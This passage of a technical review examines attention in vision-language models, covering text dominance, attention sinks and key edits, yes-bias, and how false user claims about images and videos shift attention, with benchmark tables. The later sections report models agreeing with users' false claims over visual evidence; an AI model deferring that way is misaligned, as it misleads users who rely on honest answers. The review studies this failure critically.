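Text dominance is weakest in the early layers, where the keys are furthest apart. If separate keys were its main cause, one would expect text dominance to rise and fall with the distance between them. MMD values from different layers may not be strictly comparable, but the mismatch is large.

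Zheng and colleagues also trained the models to bring the two sets of keys closer together. Afterwards, text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B attended more to the image in most layers. Some of this rise could be due to the training data, because they compared the result with the original model, not with one that had received ordinary training on the same data. On a mathematics benchmark, adding only the penalty for separated keys to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 35.0% to 36.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 68.10% to 68.16% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

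In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) gave PaliGemma-3B pictures with captions, chose eight meaningful words from each caption, and found the image token most similar to each word. When they replaced those image tokens with the vectors for the words, attention to those positions rose in the early, middle and late layers.

This fits the idea that models favour vectors that look like text, but Shanbhag and colleagues offer a different explanation. Image tokens have already passed through a vision encoder, so they already carry a lot of meaning and need little further processing, while word vectors need to gather context first. On this view, low attention to the image in early layers does not mean the model isn't using it. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, because it used only 100 samples and each inserted word also appeared in the caption,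 so the repetition may have attracted attention.

### Redundant tokens and long answers

Wu and colleagues attribute much of text dominance to the number of image tokens, many of which carry overlapping information. Besides repeating tokens, as described earlier, they dropped 90% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro, either at random or by keeping the 10% that the vision encoder attended to most.

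| Image tokens | MDI in the last two layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| 10%, chosen at random | 3.49 | 30.29% |
| 10%, chosen by the encoder's attention | 3.46 | 33.70% |

This is good evidence that the index depends heavily on the number of tokens. The index is also a poor measure of how the image is used, since the two reduced versions had almost the same index but differed by more than three points in accuracy. The image's total attention must have dropped by roughly half relative to the attention on each text token. With a tenth of the tokens left and an unchanged total, the index would have fallen to about 1.6, but it fell only to about 3.5.

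Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 61% of 2,000 questions about videos correctly when it had all the video tokens. Its accuracy rose to 64% with only the half that received the most attention, and fell to 58% with a random half. Many of the tokens were evidently redundant, so low average attention to video tokens is not necessarily a fault.

Another proposed cause of the imbalance is the text the model itself generates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues followed two open-ended answers and found that attention to the image fell as the text grew longer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues expect the same dilution when a model reasons at length before answering. This dilution may matter a great deal in long answers, but it can't explain the imbalance at the first answer token, when the model hasn't written anything yet. It also can't directly raise Wu and colleagues' index, which counts only attention to the prompt.

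### Training mostly on text

Vision-language models usually start from a language model that has been trained on far more text than the image data added later. Even when training includes images, it normally rewards only predicting text, which a model can often do without using the image. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' ScienceQA test, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92.7% of questions correctly with the image and a written hint, 68.1% with the hint alone, and 57.3% with neither.

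Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Intrinsic Visual Representation Capability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that image tokens become more alike in deeper layers, which suggests that the model discards visual detail it does not need for predicting text. When they also trained the model to reconstruct hidden image tokens, the image tokens stayed more distinct and received more attention. This is more direct evidence than a model's accuracy without the image, because the experiment changed the training. However, the method also let image tokens attend to one another in both directions and changed how the model represents their positions, so the reconstruction task may not account for the whole effect.

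*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) instead favours training material in which the image is more informative. After this training, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the image a larger share of attention in all layers and was more accurate when the prompt contained misleading text. Both changes followed from the same training, so the result does not show that one caused the other.

### How often models follow the text

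Attention measurements do not show which source a model follows when text and image disagree. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested which source ten models follow, using 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the correct answer and one that supported a wrong answer. A third version added an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

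They defined a text preference ratio using each model's answers from the image alone and from the text alone. Among items where these two answers differed, p_txt is the share for which the final answer matched the text-only answer, and p_img is the share for which it matched the image-only answer:

text preference = p_txt / (p_txt + p_img)

The table gives results for photographs, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, false description | Text preference, false description |
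|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| Phi3.5 | 75.7 | 35.2 | 74.1 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

These models are from 2024, and the differences between their text preferences are now more informative than the levels. Text preference also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet's was 3.2% on documents and 29.1% on mathematical figures, though LLaVA-NeXT-7B's was above 84% on both.

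Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some with true, false or irrelevant text, had a much larger effect, raising LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false descriptions from 28.7% to 71.3%. Models also tended to follow the text when their confidence was high given only the text and low given only the image.

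Prompt order also mattered in Phi3.5, where placing the text before the image increased the model's preference for text, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model inherited a bias towards certain positions from its language model. Another possible cause is the causal mask, which lets a false description placed first change the image tokens themselves, even if later tokens give the image as much attention as before.

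Deng and colleagues attribute text preference to the imbalance in training data. For a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples with images, their upper bound on the error for text contains the term M/(N + M) × ε, and their bound for images with text contains N/(N + M) × ε, where ε reflects the mismatch between the two kinds of data. With nine times as many text-only examples, ε is multiplied by 0.1 in the bound for text and by 0.9 in the bound for images with text. The larger bound makes larger errors on images plausible but does not prove that they occur, and the theorem does not concern attention.

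### What the baseline implies for false claims

The baseline helps to predict dilution. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average text token received about 0.005 of the attention on the prompt. If a user added a 24-token claim whose tokens scored like the rest of the text, the claim would receive about 11% of the attention and lower the image's share from 54% to about 49%. In the first two layers, where the average text token received only 0.0006, the image's share would fall from 95% to 94%. Dilution alone could therefore explain a five-point drop in the late layers compared with a question that has no added claim.

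A high index does not show that a model will defer to false text, either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had twice the late-layer index of LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet in Deng and colleagues' tests the related Qwen2-VL-7B followed false text far less often than LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The image's total share of attention, 54% for Qwen and 28% for LLaVA, gives the opposite ranking, which does fit the behaviour. But these are different model versions on different tasks, and two model families are too few to establish a relationship.

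Under the attention hypothesis, a false claim draws attention away from the image, and the baseline alone cannot show such a change. A model could give text most of its attention, divide that attention the same way whether a claim is true or false, and still defer to the text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's text preference was 86.3% with true descriptions and 85.5% with false ones. These figures cover partly different items, because each includes only cases where the image-only and text-only answers differed. Still, they are what one would expect from a model that relies on text whether or not it is true, and in such a model, attention to the image would not need to fall in response to a false claim.

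## Attention sinks and how they distort the measurements

The visual share counts every image token equally. In many models, a few image tokens receive much of the attention that goes to the image, whatever the user asks, but contribute little to the answer. These tokens are attention sinks, like the first token of the prompt. When attention moves to or from them, the visual share changes even if the model uses the picture as before.

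### Why softmax attention produces sinks

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so an attention head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to its function. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and links sinks to this surplus attention. The usual sink is the first token. In LLaMA and other common language models, it often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

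A sink can switch off an attention head. If nearly all the head's weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head's output is close to zero too. For example, one head in the language model Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening token.

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a softmax model must form an attention sink to perform some tasks. In the task used for the proof, each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the opening token, and at every other position it must output zero. Any one-layer softmax model that does this with a small enough error must give almost all its attention to the opening token at every position except the trigger.

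The proof works by contradiction. If the model gave an ordinary token noticeable weight at a position where the output should be zero, that token's value vector would have to be almost zero. But then the model could not reproduce the token's content at the trigger, as the task requires. Only the opening token can have a value vector near zero without causing this problem, because it has no content to reproduce. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. If ReLU replaces the softmax, the weights need not sum to 1, and a model can solve the task without any sink.

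The opening token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, according to *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which named the phenomenon. In that study, a softmax variant whose weights may sum to less than 1 only partly reduced the problem. Putting a dedicated learnable token at the start of every training text worked much better.

### Recognising sinks by a few very large values

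Sink tokens often have unusual hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few tokens in LLaMA2-7B had very large values in two fixed dimensions, 1415 and 2533. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. These values appeared from the second layer onwards, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and attention then concentrated on those tokens.

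Setting the large values to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages over other texts left accuracy at 69%. The model evidently needs these values, but only as constants that carry no information about the text.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains how very large values in a token's hidden state attract attention to that token. Before each attention step, the model rescales every hidden state to the same length. If a few values are thousands of times larger than the rest, they account for nearly all of that length, and the other values shrink to almost nothing. These tokens therefore end up with nearly the same vector, and nearly the same key, in every prompt. In some heads, the queries are closer to this fixed key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, so those heads attend to the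 sink.

Sinks can occur without very large values. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a different kind of normalisation, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 153, but their measure of how common sinks are rose from 46% to 61%. A rule that detects sinks by their large values can therefore miss them in some models.

### Visual sinks

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B attended strongly to the same few irrelevant patches whichever word it was processing. The image tokens for these patches had very large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two as in LLaMA2-7B, from which LLaVA's language model derives. The researchers turned this into a detection rule. For a hidden state x with D dimensions, they compute:

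φ(x) = max over the sink dimensions d of |x[d]| / √((1/D) Σᵢ x[i]²)

A token's score is its largest sink-dimension value relative to the typical size of its values. An image token with a score of at least 20 counts as a visual sink. Some tokens that receive little attention also meet this threshold, but including them hardly matters when subtracting the sinks' attention.

Visual sinks were in the background only slightly more often than image tokens in general (90.5% compared with 82.9% in one set of photographs, and 93.7% compared with 90.5% in another), so a token's position in the picture is a poor way to identify a sink.

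Kang and colleagues tested whether the model used the visual sinks by stopping text tokens from attending to them. Performance hardly changed, but it fell considerably when they blocked the same number of random image tokens instead. They also found that, after accounting for the value vectors, the visual sinks contributed much less to the attention output than other image tokens did.

Their method, Visual Attention Redistribution, tries to use this surplus attention. It first selects heads that give at least 0.2 of their attention to the image, with a high proportion of that going to non-sink tokens. In these heads, it takes 60% of the weight on all sinks and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Suppose a head gives 0.50 to the opening token, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.25 to other image tokens and 0.20 to the question. The method takes 0.6 × 0.55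 = 0.33 from the sinks and raises the other image tokens from 0.25 to 0.58. In a head like this, most of the extra attention comes from the opening token (0.30) and little from the visual sinks (0.03).

The gains were consistent but mostly small. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.5% on GQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, and from 84.8% to 85.9% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 0.2 points on GQA. The researchers tuned one setting separately for each type of task on a tenth of the test items, which may have inflated the results slightly. When they applied the method to every head, LLaVA scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried, so moving attention to the image can also leave a model unable to answer.

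### Visual sinks in ten models

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares ten more recent models on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs. Each photograph comes with a box around the object, so attention to the object can be separated from attention to sinks. The paper defines a visual sink as an image token outside the box that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention were spread evenly over all image tokens.

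The table gives the number of visual sinks per photograph and their share of the attention within the image, at the layer where that share peaks. It also gives the share of the question's total attention that goes to the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention. For the Gemma models, the text sink's share covers only the layers where the question can attend to that token.

| Model | Language model | Visual sinks per photograph | Their share of attention within the image | Text sink's share of all attention |
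|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% | 75% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% | 65% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% | 77% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 62% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% | 49% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4 | 4.4 | 63% | 10% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4 | 2.7 | 66% | 21% |
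| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma-4 | 2.6 | 81% | 22% |

In seven of the models, visual sinks receive between a quarter and four fifths of the attention to the image, and in the other three at most 12%. Qwen3-VL-8B encodes a V* photograph as about 3,300 image tokens, and four of them receive two thirds of the attention to the image at the layer where their share is highest. In the Qwen3 models, the sinks appear about halfway through the layers and persist until the second-to-last, so they distort late-layer measurements most.

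The sinks depended little on the question. When a generic prompt replaced it, the overlap between the two sets of sinks was 0.73 to 0.92, where 1 means identical sets.

### Evidence that the language model creates them

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models. Visual sinks receive 2% of the attention within the image in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B. This suggests that the language model affects the strength of the sinks more than the encoder does, though this is only one pair of models, and they may also differ in their training. Size also matters, since the two smallest models with a Qwen3 language model have weak sinks.

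Stronger evidence comes from the keys. If an image token becomes a sink in the same way as the opening token, its key should point in the same direction as the text sink's key. Zhang, Martin and colleagues measured this with a cosine, after subtracting the average image key so that anything common to all image tokens drops out:

cⱼ = cos(kⱼ − k̄, kₜ − k̄)

Here kⱼ is the key of image token j, kₜ is the key of the text sink and k̄ is the average image key. They measured how well this score identifies sinks by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random sink above a random image token that isn't a sink, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cosine reached at least 0.99 in all seven models with strong sinks. The length of the hidden state, which very large values would increase, worked well in the Qwen3 models and Pixtral but scored as low as 0.25 in one Gemma model. This confirms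 that large values are an unreliable sign of a sink, although Kang and colleagues' rule looks at particular dimensions rather than overall length.

The researchers then changed the keys of image tokens in four models, using 20 photographs. In the three with Qwen3 language models, the sinks' share of attention to the image fell to zero when the text sink's direction was removed from their keys, but hardly changed when a random direction was removed. When eight random image tokens were given the text sink's key, they received 91–97% of the attention to the image in all four models. So in these models, the direction of the key causes the concentration of attention.

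### Moving the attention back to the text sink

The same idea gives a way to remove visual sinks throughout a model. In each layer, the method flags image tokens whose cosine with the text sink's key exceeds 0.5. If û is the direction of the text sink's key, scaled to length 1, and m is the median of k·û over all image tokens, it edits each flagged key as follows:

new kⱼ = kⱼ − (kⱼ·û − m)û

This sets the sink key's component along the direction that attracts attention to an ordinary size, and leaves the rest of the key, the queries and the values unchanged. If more than 2% of a layer's image tokens exceed the threshold, the method skips that layer, because the direction is then a feature of the image as a whole.

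The table shows the effect in the four models that have strong visual sinks and whose layers can all reach the text sink. All figures except those in the last column compare values before and after the edit, in per cent.

| Model | Text sink's share of all attention | Most-attended image token lies on the target | Accuracy | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67 | 0 → 47 | 73 → 73 | 99 |
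| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68 | 0 → 41 | 73 → 73 | 98 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65 | 0 → 72 | 71 → 68 | 94 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51 | 0 → 16 | 50 → 50 | 97 |

The attention went back to the text sink rather than to the rest of the image, and attention to the target did not rise. The target became the most-attended place only because the sinks no longer received more attention than it did. In these models, visual sinks held 29–77% of the attention within the image at the peak layer but supplied only 3–16% of the attention output, measured by vector length, because their value vectors are very short.

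These results seriously weaken the case for using the visual share as a measure of looking. The edit must have lowered the image's share of all attention by roughly 10 to 21 percentage points, yet at least 94% of the answers stayed the same. That drop is larger than the rise of 3 to 6 points that Gupta and colleagues found when a model named the fruit in a photograph.

The attention that remains after the edit better indicates what the question is about. Zhang, Martin and colleagues let the models reason step by step and, at the first point where a model was uncertain about its next word, inserted an enlarged crop of the region with the most attention. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the target 78% of the time when it was chosen from the unedited attention and 10% when it was chosen after the edit. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, crops chosen from the unedited attention raised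 accuracy by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 points for crops chosen after the edit.

They also tried spreading the visual sinks' attention over the rest of the image, as Kang and colleagues had proposed. In Qwen3-VL-8B this multiplied attention to the target by up to 2.6, but accuracy did not improve. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Kang and colleagues chose heads more selectively and also took attention from the text sinks. Even so, the result is evidence against the simple idea that more attention to the right object produces better answers.

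### Where the edit fails

The Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers use a sliding window, which limits each token's attention to the tokens shortly before it, so the question tokens cannot attend to the text sink at the start of the prompt. A few image tokens act as sinks instead. The model does use these tokens, since their value vectors have ordinary size and they supply most of the attention output in those layers. The edit did not remove the sinks, and it noticeably changed the answers of two of the three Gemma models (in the smallest, only 78% of answers stayed the same).

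Reducing the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261 let the whole prompt fit inside the window. The image's share of attention in these layers then fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, and much of the difference went to the text before the image. The smaller image also shows less detail, so the window may not explain the whole drop. But the drop is so large that the image's share in such models probably depends heavily on which other tokens are inside the window.

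The edit also lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 68% to 61%, although this model has only weak visual sinks. The edit had accidentally created a new sink in one early layer. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited gave an accuracy of 65%, about the same as the 66% the original model scored on a second run.

### System tokens and the habit of saying yes

Sinks in the text can matter too. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied yes-bias, the tendency to answer "yes" to yes/no questions whatever the image shows. They propose that system tokens, meaning everything before the image, take up attention that both the image and the question need, whereas most explanations of such errors hold that the model attends too little to the image.

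They tested this by taking all the attention away from the system tokens and dividing it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. If the original shares are S for the system tokens, I for the image and T for the question, the new shares are:

new image share = I / (I + T), new question share = T / (I + T)

With S = 0.70, I = 0.18 and T = 0.12, attention to the image rises to 0.60 and attention to the question rises to 0.40. Both grow by the same factor, so the image's share of the attention to the image and later text stays at 60%.

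The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and changed only the last 8 of its 32 layers. Five of the six benchmarks test whether the model can tell very similar images or captions apart. The sixth, MME, includes many questions about landmarks, artworks and types of scene. The table gives results before and after the change, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Questions whose correct answer is "yes" |
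|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 83.7 → 88.4 | 44.7 → 32.6 | 34.1 |
| HallusionBench | 45.6 → 53.3 | 89.8 → 59.6 | 42.2 |
| NaturalBench | 60.2 → 66.0 | 85.7 → 66.7 | 50.0 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5 → 62.8 | 92.0 → 85.7 | 50.0 |
| Winoground | 53.4 → 57.9 | 95.4 → 75.4 | 50.0 |
| MME | 79.0 → 72.8 | 42.3 → 29.0 | 50.0 |

Removing attention from the system tokens without moving it elsewhere made little difference. Accuracy on HallusionBench was 45.6% before any change, 47.2% after moving attention from the question to the image, 51.5% after moving it from the system tokens to the image, and 58.0% after moving it from the system tokens to the question. Moving the system tokens' attention to the question helped more than moving it to the image, which suggests that too little attention to the image isn't the whole problem.

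Chan and colleagues suggest that attention to system tokens makes the model rely on a coarse summary of the image and question. Such a summary would be enough to recognise a landmark but not to notice a small difference between two captions, which could explain why MME scores fell. In support, they found that image and question vectors became less similar after the redistribution.

A simpler explanation is that the redistribution shifted the model towards answering "no" in general, without any finer reading of the image. It reduced "yes" answers on all six benchmarks, which improved accuracy on the five where the model said "yes" too often and lowered it on MME, where the model already said "yes" too rarely. Similarly, of POPE's three parts, accuracy improved on the one with the most excess "yes" answers and fell slightly on the other two.

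The effect also depends on the model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B behaved much like LLaVA-1.5-7B, but in LLaVA-1.5-13B the proportional redistribution did not consistently help and often made the bias worse. In Qwen2-VL-7B it never improved accuracy by more than half a point. The study is good evidence that attention to system tokens affects yes/no answers in two small LLaVA models, but weak evidence about current models.

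Yes-bias can also look like deference. If a user says that there are two pineapples and asks "Are there two?", a model with this bias might have said "yes" even if the user had not made the claim. A study that uses yes/no questions therefore needs items on which agreeing with the false claim means saying "no". Moving attention from system tokens to the text may not reduce deference, because the text includes the false claim.

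### How the visual share can mislead

Suppose the pineapple prompt contains either a true claim or a false one of the same length. With the true claim, the image receives 0.36 of the attention, including 0.20 that goes to visual sinks. The table gives two possible outcomes with the false claim.

| Share of all attention | True claim | False claim, outcome A | False claim, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
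| Opening token (text sink) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Visual sinks | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Other image tokens | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Question and claim | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Visual share | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

In outcome A, the visual share falls by more than a quarter, but only because attention has moved from one kind of sink to another, and the tokens that carry the picture's content receive as much attention as before. In outcome B, the visual share stays at 0.36 while attention to those tokens falls by more than a third. A study that reported only the visual share would conclude that the false claim draws attention away from the image in outcome A but not in outcome B, when the reverse is true.

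Leaving out only the opening token does not solve the problem. With the true claim, the image would then receive 60% of the attention that goes to the image and the later text, compared with 52% in outcome A and 60% in outcome B. Leaving out the visual sinks as well gives 40%, 40% and 29%, which match what happened.

### Corrections for studies of false claims

For each layer, a study of false claims should separately report the attention to text sinks, visual sinks, other image tokens, the claim and the remaining text. These shares sum to 1, so a reader can see where any lost attention went. If the position of the disputed object is known, the object's share is also worth reporting. Zhang, Martin and colleagues found that the heads that attended most to visual sinks attended least to the target, so an average over heads can hide a change in the heads that locate the object.

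The sinks should be identified by their keys or hidden states, not by how much attention they receive. In the three models with weak visual sinks, 25–86% of the image tokens above the 100-fold threshold lay on the target, so discarding them would have removed some of the most useful attention. A threshold on attention could also count the same token as a sink under one claim and not under the other. Keys avoid this problem when the image comes before the claim, because the image tokens and therefore the visual sinks are then the same in both prompts. If the claim comes first, the researcher has to identify the sinks separately for each prompt.

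Before subtracting a sink, the researcher should also check how much it contributes to the attention output, using the length of its weighted value vector. Leaving out visual sinks removes mostly noise in Qwen3-VL-8B, but in Gemma-4 it would remove tokens the model relies on.

Finally, a study should correct the measured attention without changing the model that produces the answers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that completely removing sinks from language models lowered performance every time, while moderately weakening them improved it. Either change could alter how often a model defers. The safest method is to subtract the sinks' weights from the recorded attention. A study that edits the keys can do so in a separate run that only records attention, as Zhang, Martin and colleagues did when they chose their crops.

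## What happens to attention when a false claim is added

Three studies that compare attention with and without a false claim or social pressure report that it moves away from the picture or towards the user's words. In all three, the prompt with the claim or pressure is also longer, so dilution probably accounts for part of the shift. Basavaraj and Chandel compare attention under true and false captions that differ in one word, but none of the three studies compares true and false claims. They are therefore evidence that a user's statement moves attention, but not that a false statement moves it more than a true one.

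### Attention to video under a false claim

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, gave each video-language model the same videos with two kinds of prompt. The neutral prompt was a question such as "How many people are in this video and what are they doing?" In the other, the user claimed to have studied the video carefully, made a false statement about it, such as "I can clearly see THREE children running together", and asked whether the model agreed. They describe a sample of 300 videos, although one sentence of their analysis refers to "all three videos".

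For each layer l, they measured the visual share of all attention at the last position, averaged over heads, and compared the two prompts:

Δₗ = video's share with the false claim − video's share with the neutral question

A Δ of −0.05 means that the video lost five percentage points of the total.

The measurements cover three models with 28 layers each, numbered 0 to 27. One is the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, which has had no instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests). The other two are instruction-tuned. The last column of the table comes from a separate test of how often each model rejects a user's false claim.

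| Model | Mean change in the video's share | Change across layers | Attention to video divided by attention to the question, neutral prompt | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base | −0.019 | Roughly even | 17.7 | 37.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.053 | Near zero in layers 0–5, about −0.15 by layer 27 | 5.6 | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.052 | Almost the same | 3.9 | 29.9% |

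The false-claim prompt quoted above is only seven or eight tokens longer than the neutral one. Wu and colleagues measured a rate of about 0.005 per text token in the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. At that rate, eight more tokens would lower the image's share of attention by about two points, whereas Sethuraman and colleagues measured a 15-point fall for the video at the last layer. The extra length alone therefore explains little of that fall.

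But the words of the claim may receive much more attention than ordinary text, because the prompt asks whether the model agrees with them. The model has to read the claim to answer, and it would have to read a true claim just as closely. The neutral question asks for a description, which the model can get only from the video. This difference in task could lower attention to the video even if the claim were true.

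A general increase in attention to the user's words could also explain much of the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models. With the neutral prompt, the instruction-tuned models gave the question about 0.050 of their attention, compared with 0.020 in the base model. If they attend 2.5 times as much to anything a user writes, the same claim would take about 2.5 times as much attention from everything else. The measured fall in attention to the video was 2.8 times as large as in the base model. The match is only approximate, because the video starts with a smaller share of attention in the instruction-tuned models, which would make the expected ratio lower than 2.5.

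For the same reason, Sethuraman and colleagues overstate how much instruction tuning reduces attention to the video when there is no false claim. They report a reduction by a factor of 4.5, from 17.7 to 3.9. But a factor of 2.5 comes from greater attention to the question, so the video's own share would have fallen by a factor of about 1.8.

### Testing whether the video affects the answer

Sethuraman and colleagues also tested directly whether the video affected the output. They kept the prompt fixed, replaced the video with random noise or a black screen, and compared the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

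KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)]

P(t) is the probability of token t with the real video, and Q(t) is its probability with the replacement. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical.

Suppose a model is asked a bare question about the pineapple photograph and gives "one" a probability of 0.9 and "two" a probability of 0.1. With random noise in place of the photograph, it gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.37, so the photograph strongly affects the answer. When a false claim is added, the model might give "one" 0.10 and "two" 0.90 with the photograph, and 0.05 and 0.95 with noise. The divergence is then only 0.02, because "two" is by far the more likely answer with or without the photograph.

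The test used one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and apparently a single real video. The table shows results for four prompts of increasing strength. Sethuraman and colleagues did not report the comparison with noise for the two intermediate prompts.

| Measure | Neutral prompt | Weak suggestion | Strong suggestion | Assertive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the video at the first answer token | 24.6% | 21.6% | 20.1% | 11.8% |
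| KL, real against black video | 4.27 | 2.06 | 2.24 | 0.48 |
| KL, real video against noise | 1.98 | – | – | 0.10 |

The KL test changes the model's visual input, so unlike attention weights, it measures the video's influence on the first token through every route, including information that reaches the last position through the question tokens. It also reflects the contents of the value vectors. With the assertive prompt, the video still received almost half as much attention as with the neutral one, but the divergence from noise was only 5% as large, so the remaining attention evidently had little effect on the first token.

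Attention and influence also changed differently under the weaker prompts. A weak suggestion lowered attention by about an eighth but halved the divergence from the black video. With the strong suggestion, attention was slightly lower than with the weak one, while the divergence was slightly higher. Sethuraman and colleagues describe both measures as falling steadily, but only attention did.

However, the strongest prompt probably did not contain a user's false claim. Its figures are identical to those for a prompt that asks for the last action in the video and lists the steps of an egg recipe in their usual order, ending with "serve". The list gives the model an obvious guess but asserts nothing about the video. If the video did end with serving, the model would give the same answer whether it used the video or guessed, so the divergence could be low even if the model had used the video.

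The first token of an answer can also be a routine word such as "The", which would be the same for any video. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the full answers to the recipe question were also the same for the real video and the black one. The experiment is good evidence that a suggestive prompt can make a model ignore a video, but it doesn't show how often a false claim has this effect.

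The black video was as long as the real one, but it received 5.0% of the attention under the neutral prompt, compared with 24.6% for the real video. The share of attention therefore depends partly on what the video shows, not just on how many tokens it takes up.

### How often the models accepted the claims

The behavioural test in the same study used 2,232 false claims about 186 first-person videos. The claims swapped the order of two events, replaced an action with a similar one ("mincing" for "slicing"), reversed a process, or changed an object's material or another attribute. The user presented each claim as a careful observation, and the model had to reply AGREE or DISAGREE.

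People rejected 89.6% of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, and the other ten models rejected between 25.5% (LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B) and 48.1% (GPT-5-nano). None of these models is current. Scale helped somewhat. Qwen2.5-VL rejected 29.9% at 7 billion parameters and 38.6% at 72 billion.

The instruction-tuned models agreed with false claims more often than the base models did. The base version of Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of the claims, and the instruction-tuned version rejected 29.1%. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the figures were 32.4% and 25.7%. The instruction-tuned versions were no worse at spotting anomalies in videos when the user made no claim, so the difference probably doesn't come from weaker vision. This is weak evidence, though, because all four models detected fewer than 10% of the anomalies.

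All the statements in the main test were false, so a model that always agrees would score zero. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the scores therefore cannot separate deference from a general habit of agreeing. True statements with the same wording would have provided a control for both the behaviour and the attention measurements.

The base model's results are hard to explain by a simple link between losing attention to the video and accepting false claims. In that model, the video's share of attention fell by only 0.019, yet the model accepted 62% of the false claims. In the instruction-tuned version, the fall was almost three times as large and acceptance rose to 71%. The larger fall might explain some of the nine-percentage-point increase, but most of the acceptance was already present in the base model, where attention had hardly fallen.

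Sethuraman and colleagues classify deference as an "override", in which the model takes in the visual information and the language model later discards it. Their direct evidence that information disappears inside the language model comes from a different task, telling whether a video is playing forwards or backwards. They trained simple classifiers to do this from the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy fell from 67.9% at layer 9 to 51.4% at layer 18, close to the 50% expected by chance.

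These classifiers used the vector of the last video token. That token comes before the text, so the causal mask prevents anything the user writes from changing its vector. The loss of information about direction therefore cannot be a response to a false claim, and the override explanation of deference depends on the fall in attention.

### Attention to images and text after an opinion

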